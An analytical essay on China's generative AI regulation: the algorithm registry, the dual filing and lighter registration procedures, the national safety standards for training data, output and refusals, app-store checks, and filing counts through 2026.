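The algorithm registry is still a registry for video feeds and trending lists. But a company that offers the public a chatbot built on its own model now needs something very close to a licence, because officials test the model and can withhold the filing number until they are satisfied. Apps that run on another company's filed model go through a lighter procedure. Outsiders took a while to work this out, and in early 2024 two well-informed scholars published accounts that seemed to contradict each other.

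### Sheehan's and Zhang's accounts

In February 2024 Sheehan wrote that regulators had begun treating registration "more like a licensing regime". Officials didn't accept a registration until they felt the model was safe and secure enough. At first, companies and regulators worked out informally what counted as safe enough. Sheehan's account is a few sentences long and doesn't name any model that officials held back.

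Angela Huyue Zhang, then a law professor at the University of Hong Kong, described a change in the opposite direction in *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). She read the 2023 rules as a licensing requirement from the start, the only one of its kind in the world, but reported that from late 2023 many firms only had to register their security assessments with the CAC's local offices instead of obtaining a licence before launch. She based this on interviews with lawyers and legal scholars in Hong Kong in December 2023, so the change she described was at most a few months old.

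It fits her wider argument that Chinese AI laws work largely as signals. The rules are vague and leave agencies and courts a lot of discretion, so companies and officials look to them for the direction the leadership favours. The final rules of July 2023 signalled support for growth by exempting services that aren't open to the public and dropping a three-month deadline for retraining a model that had produced illegal content. Zhang also thinks the state is reluctant to regulate strictly because it invests in AI companies, supplies them with data and buys their products. A weak economy and American chip controls made it more reluctant.

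Zhang argues that the requirement had not held back the big companies, since eleven firms, including Baidu, received approval on 31 August 2023, two weeks after the rules took effect. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because Baidu had released an invitation-only version of its chatbot, Ernie, that March, according to Singer and Sheehan, and had to wait about five months before it could open the service to everyone. Zhang also cites Baidu's founder, Robin Li, who said in January 2024 that Chinese developers had introduced 238 large language models and that only about 40 had approval. She uses the gap to show how much AI escapes oversight, but some of the unapproved models may have been waiting for approval.

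### The two procedures

Later in 2024, a pseudonymous contributor to ChinaTalk compared the two accounts and tried to resolve the dispute using official documents, Chinese legal commentary and ChinaTalk's interviews with lawyers. Sheehan commented on a draft, so the investigation wasn't entirely independent. The contributor found that China had two procedures, which Chinese lawyers were calling a "dual registration system" (双备案制).

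The first step is the original algorithm filing, which ChinaTalk's sources described as relatively easy and largely a formality. Many products need no further step. A company may have to file twice for one model if it sells the model in different ways. Baidu, for example, has one filing for Ernie's consumer app and website and another for the business version.

The second is the generative AI filing, which generally applies to chatbots, image generators and other generative services for the public. Guangzhou's guide sets out the steps:

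1. The company notifies the provincial CAC office and receives a form.
2. It assesses its own model, prepares the documents and sets up test accounts.
3. The provincial office reviews the documents and tests the model.
4. If the model does not pass, the company revises the documents or adjusts the model in line with the office's feedback, then submits it again.
5. If it passes, the provincial office sends the case to the national CAC, which reviews the documents again and makes its own technical review.
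6. The company receives a filing number or has to start over.

The documents include the company's rules for labelling training data, its list of blocked keywords and the questions it used to test the model. Under the guide, the company also provides two kinds of test account, one with its extra content checks switched on and one with them off, so officials can see both what the model produces by itself and what reaches the user. This is a much closer inspection than anything in the 2022 manual.

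It is less clear who does the testing. Some lawyers told ChinaTalk that the CAC had outsourced it to third-party agencies, but ChinaTalk could not identify them. Its sources also disagreed about whether the provincial offices ran their own tests or only forwarded the papers to Beijing. The Guangzhou guide supports the view that they ran their own, at least in Guangdong province. ChinaTalk found no official document describing what the testers look for, but everyone it spoke to agreed that controlling content was the top priority.

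One of the lawyers said a company can't really fail. If its model falls short, the company adjusts it and tries again, and some companies may repeat this for a long time. The process is still a licence in practice, since the company can't offer the service in the meantime.

The two procedures partly reconcile the scholars' accounts. Sheehan was describing models for the public, which go through official testing. Zhang's lawyers may have been thinking of products that needed only the easy algorithm filing, but they spoke of registering security assessments with local offices, whereas algorithm filing goes through a national website. They may equally have been describing the first half of the generative AI filing, in which a company gives its assessment to a local office. If that office then tests the model and sends it back, filing locally amounts to needing permission.

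### Old text, new practice

In practice, companies had to submit a new set of documents and undergo official tests under the generative AI rules, and the CAC published the results in a separate list. This complicates the claim that the CAC reused the registry, even though the text of the rules carried over the 2022 procedure and suggested the old registry would simply gain more entries.

Some of this came from an older security assessment for new technologies, which also involved the police. ChinaTalk reports that in summer 2023 some lawyers called the new procedure "security assessment 2.0" because officials had fallen back on the older one. That arrangement was temporary, and the CAC soon became the only agency in charge. One lawyer said, "Practice started first, and then formal law-making may follow later." Two years later, Pi and colleagues still found no explicit legal basis for the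 mix of consultation and testing that companies go through.

The registry therefore mainly gave the generative AI filing legal cover and a first step. This helped the CAC, which could start testing chatbots within weeks because an existing rule required companies to file, and nobody had to write the testing into law first. It helped companies less, since the 2022 limits on delay and refusal do little for a firm when officials keep sending its model back.

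Pi and colleagues go further than Sheehan and call the whole system "pre-market approval", deliberately treating the different procedures as one. The label fits the generative AI filing well, but not recommendation algorithms, which the rules let companies launch before filing.

### The tests a model has to pass

In October 2023 the standards committee TC260 published a draft that set numerical thresholds for safety. As Sheehan describes it, objectionable content had to make up less than 4 percent of each training dataset, and more than 90 percent of a model's answers to sensitive prompts had to be acceptable. The draft also limited how often a model could refuse questions on sensitive topics.

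National Technical Committee 260 published the finished version in February 2024 as a technical document, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). It added a check on the security of the hardware and software behind a model. It also called for companies to submit a report of their safety assessment when they filed, which tied the standard to the filing.

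The national standard of November 2025 then replaced this document. Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025) sets these main requirements:

- **Training data.** A company must sample each source before collecting from it and sample the data again afterwards. If more than 5 percent of the content is illegal or "unhealthy", the company can't use that source.
- **Output.** At least 90 percent of sampled output must be free of all 31 types of risk in the standard's annex.
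- **Refusals.** The model must refuse questions that are obviously extreme or obviously meant to draw out illegal content, and must answer all others.
- **Labelling of training data.** The people who label a batch can't also review it, and at least one reviewer must approve every item used for safety training.

The limit on bad training data is slightly looser than in the 2023 draft. The output test applies to what the model generates before any further processing, which would explain why Guangzhou asks for a test account without the extra checks. A company can't pass just by putting a keyword filter in front of a model whose own output would fail. It also can't pass by having the model decline every political question, at least under the written rules.

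A model can fail on one in ten sampled answers and still meet the standard. That is a lenient threshold for a government so concerned with public opinion, and it may reflect who wrote the standard. Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek helped draft it, along with a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security. According to its introduction, the standard supports filing, registration and testing, and Pi and colleagues describe it as the de facto benchmark for filing a large model. In a note to the English translation, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology wrote that it was unclear how enforceable the stricter measures are, given the fierce competition and quick turnover of models in China. Officials have the most leverage before they issue the filing number, but ChinaTalk found that they also stay in touch with companies after launch, much as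 they do with online platforms.

### The lighter registration

By mid-2024 the CAC was having trouble keeping up. One lawyer told ChinaTalk that the agency was considering sorting models by risk, so that only the riskiest would need the full procedure. In August 2024 the CAC's head, Zhuang Rongwen, promised to improve the filing process and reduce its cost to companies.

The relief introduced since then depends on how developers build their products. If an app calls a model that has already been through the generative AI filing, its developer only has to register the app (登记) with the local CAC office. This saves officials from retesting the model for every app that uses it, but it is a cruder way to sort products than by risk. A virtual friend and a homework helper can both use the simpler registration if they run on a filed model, although the virtual friend must also meet the companion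 rules.

| | Algorithm filing | Generative AI filing | Registration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covers | Algorithms that meet the public opinion test | Generative AI services for the public | Apps that call a filed model |
| Goes to | The CAC's online system | Provincial office, then national CAC | Local CAC office |
| Assessment report | Yes | Yes | No |
| Official testing | No | Yes | Guangzhou asks for test accounts |
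| Result | Filing number | Separate filing number | Launch number |

Registration is lighter but not automatic. The Guangzhou guide exempts these apps from the assessment report, but it lists the other documents for both routes, and apps get a launch number only after a review. It also describes the same path up to the national CAC for both, whereas the CAC's notices say that local offices handle registration. Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), written by lawyers, still described a "dual filing" process, and the unified filing system of November 2026 hasn't obviously ended it. Eleven days after that system opened, the CAC was still telling providers of generative AI to go through their local offices.

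### App stores as gatekeepers

A filing duty backed by a small fine would not stop many companies, but losing access to users might. Zhang reports that in 2023, shortly before the generative AI rules took effect, Apple had to remove about a hundred chatbot apps from its Chinese store. Some app stores have since begun to require an algorithm filing number for new listings, according to Pi and colleagues. A company that depends on those stores must therefore complete even the easy filing before it can launch.

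The checks have become more systematic. TechNode's *Apple adds generative AI compliance filings to App Store Connect in China* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Apple added a page where developers declare generative AI features, such as chatbots, image generation and face editing, in apps they distribute in mainland China. Developers must provide this information when they submit a new app, and by 31 January 2027 for existing apps. Those who use another company's technology may have to upload their agreement with it. The CAC also requires apps already on the market to display the name and number of the filed or registered model they use, so users and rivals can spot an app without one.

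Regulators also act directly. In March 2026, Wuxi's internet regulator summoned a company that had not registered its AI application or carried out the required safety evaluations (MLex's *AI company in China's Jiangsu summoned over registration breach as oversight tightens* (2026)). Chambers warns that the CAC may take down unfiled services, particularly those with many users or illegal content. A small service without illegal content might therefore go unnoticed for some time.

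### Counting the filings

ChinaTalk reported that 190 models had completed the generative AI filing by August 2024. By 31 October 2026 the total had reached 1,245 services, and another 955 applications had completed the lighter registration, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). New registrations now outnumber new filings. In September and October 2026, local offices registered 224 applications, while the CAC added 133 filings, including three for AI that runs on the phone itself.

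People often confuse these totals with those of the algorithm registry, which had 5,822 entries by November 2025. Generative AI accounted for about 5,000 of them, roughly four times the number of generative AI filings a year later. The two counts can't be added together, because a single chatbot may appear in both, and more than once in the registry. Even specialists confuse them. Singer and Sheehan describe the 238 generative AI services filed in 2024 as approvals for the "algorithm registry", but the figure comes from the other procedure.

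They cite the 2024 figure, along with 64 filings in 2023, as a sign that officials had grown more confident in their ability to control what chatbots say. The comparison exaggerates the change, because the first approvals came on 31 August 2023 and the 64 filings cover only four months. The monthly rate rose by about a quarter, from about 16 filings in 2023 to about 20 in 2024, while the yearly total almost quadrupled.

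Most of the acceleration seems to have come late in 2024. Cui (2025), in *Number of generative AI services developed in China surges*, gives the CAC's totals as 188 in August and 302 in December. This increase followed Zhuang's promise of a smoother process, which fits Singer and Sheehan's reading. But Cui's article, published in the state newspaper *China Daily*, presents the same numbers as evidence of a boom in new services, and more products would mean more filings even if officials were as strict as before. Companies had also had a year to learn what the testers wanted. MLex's *China's generative AI services see surge in filings, registration in 2024* (2025) also reports 105 local registrations in 2024, so some apps were already bypassing the full procedure.

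Another reason for the easing, according to Singer and Sheehan, is that a chatbot answers one person at a time, so an awkward reply about Taiwan does less damage than a viral post. Officials who believed this could approve more models without being any more confident that they could control them.

A pass rate would help to choose between these explanations, but the CAC publishes only successful filings. The nearest substitute is an estimate by the news outlet 36Kr in May 2024 that about 45 percent of China's 305 models had filed. That is well above the share implied by Robin Li's figures in January and might suggest that approvals were outpacing new models. But the two counts may not cover the same things, and Li's figure of about 40 approved models is lower than the CAC's 64 for the month before. The 36Kr estimate also includes 60 models from academic institutions, some of which may never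 have applied.
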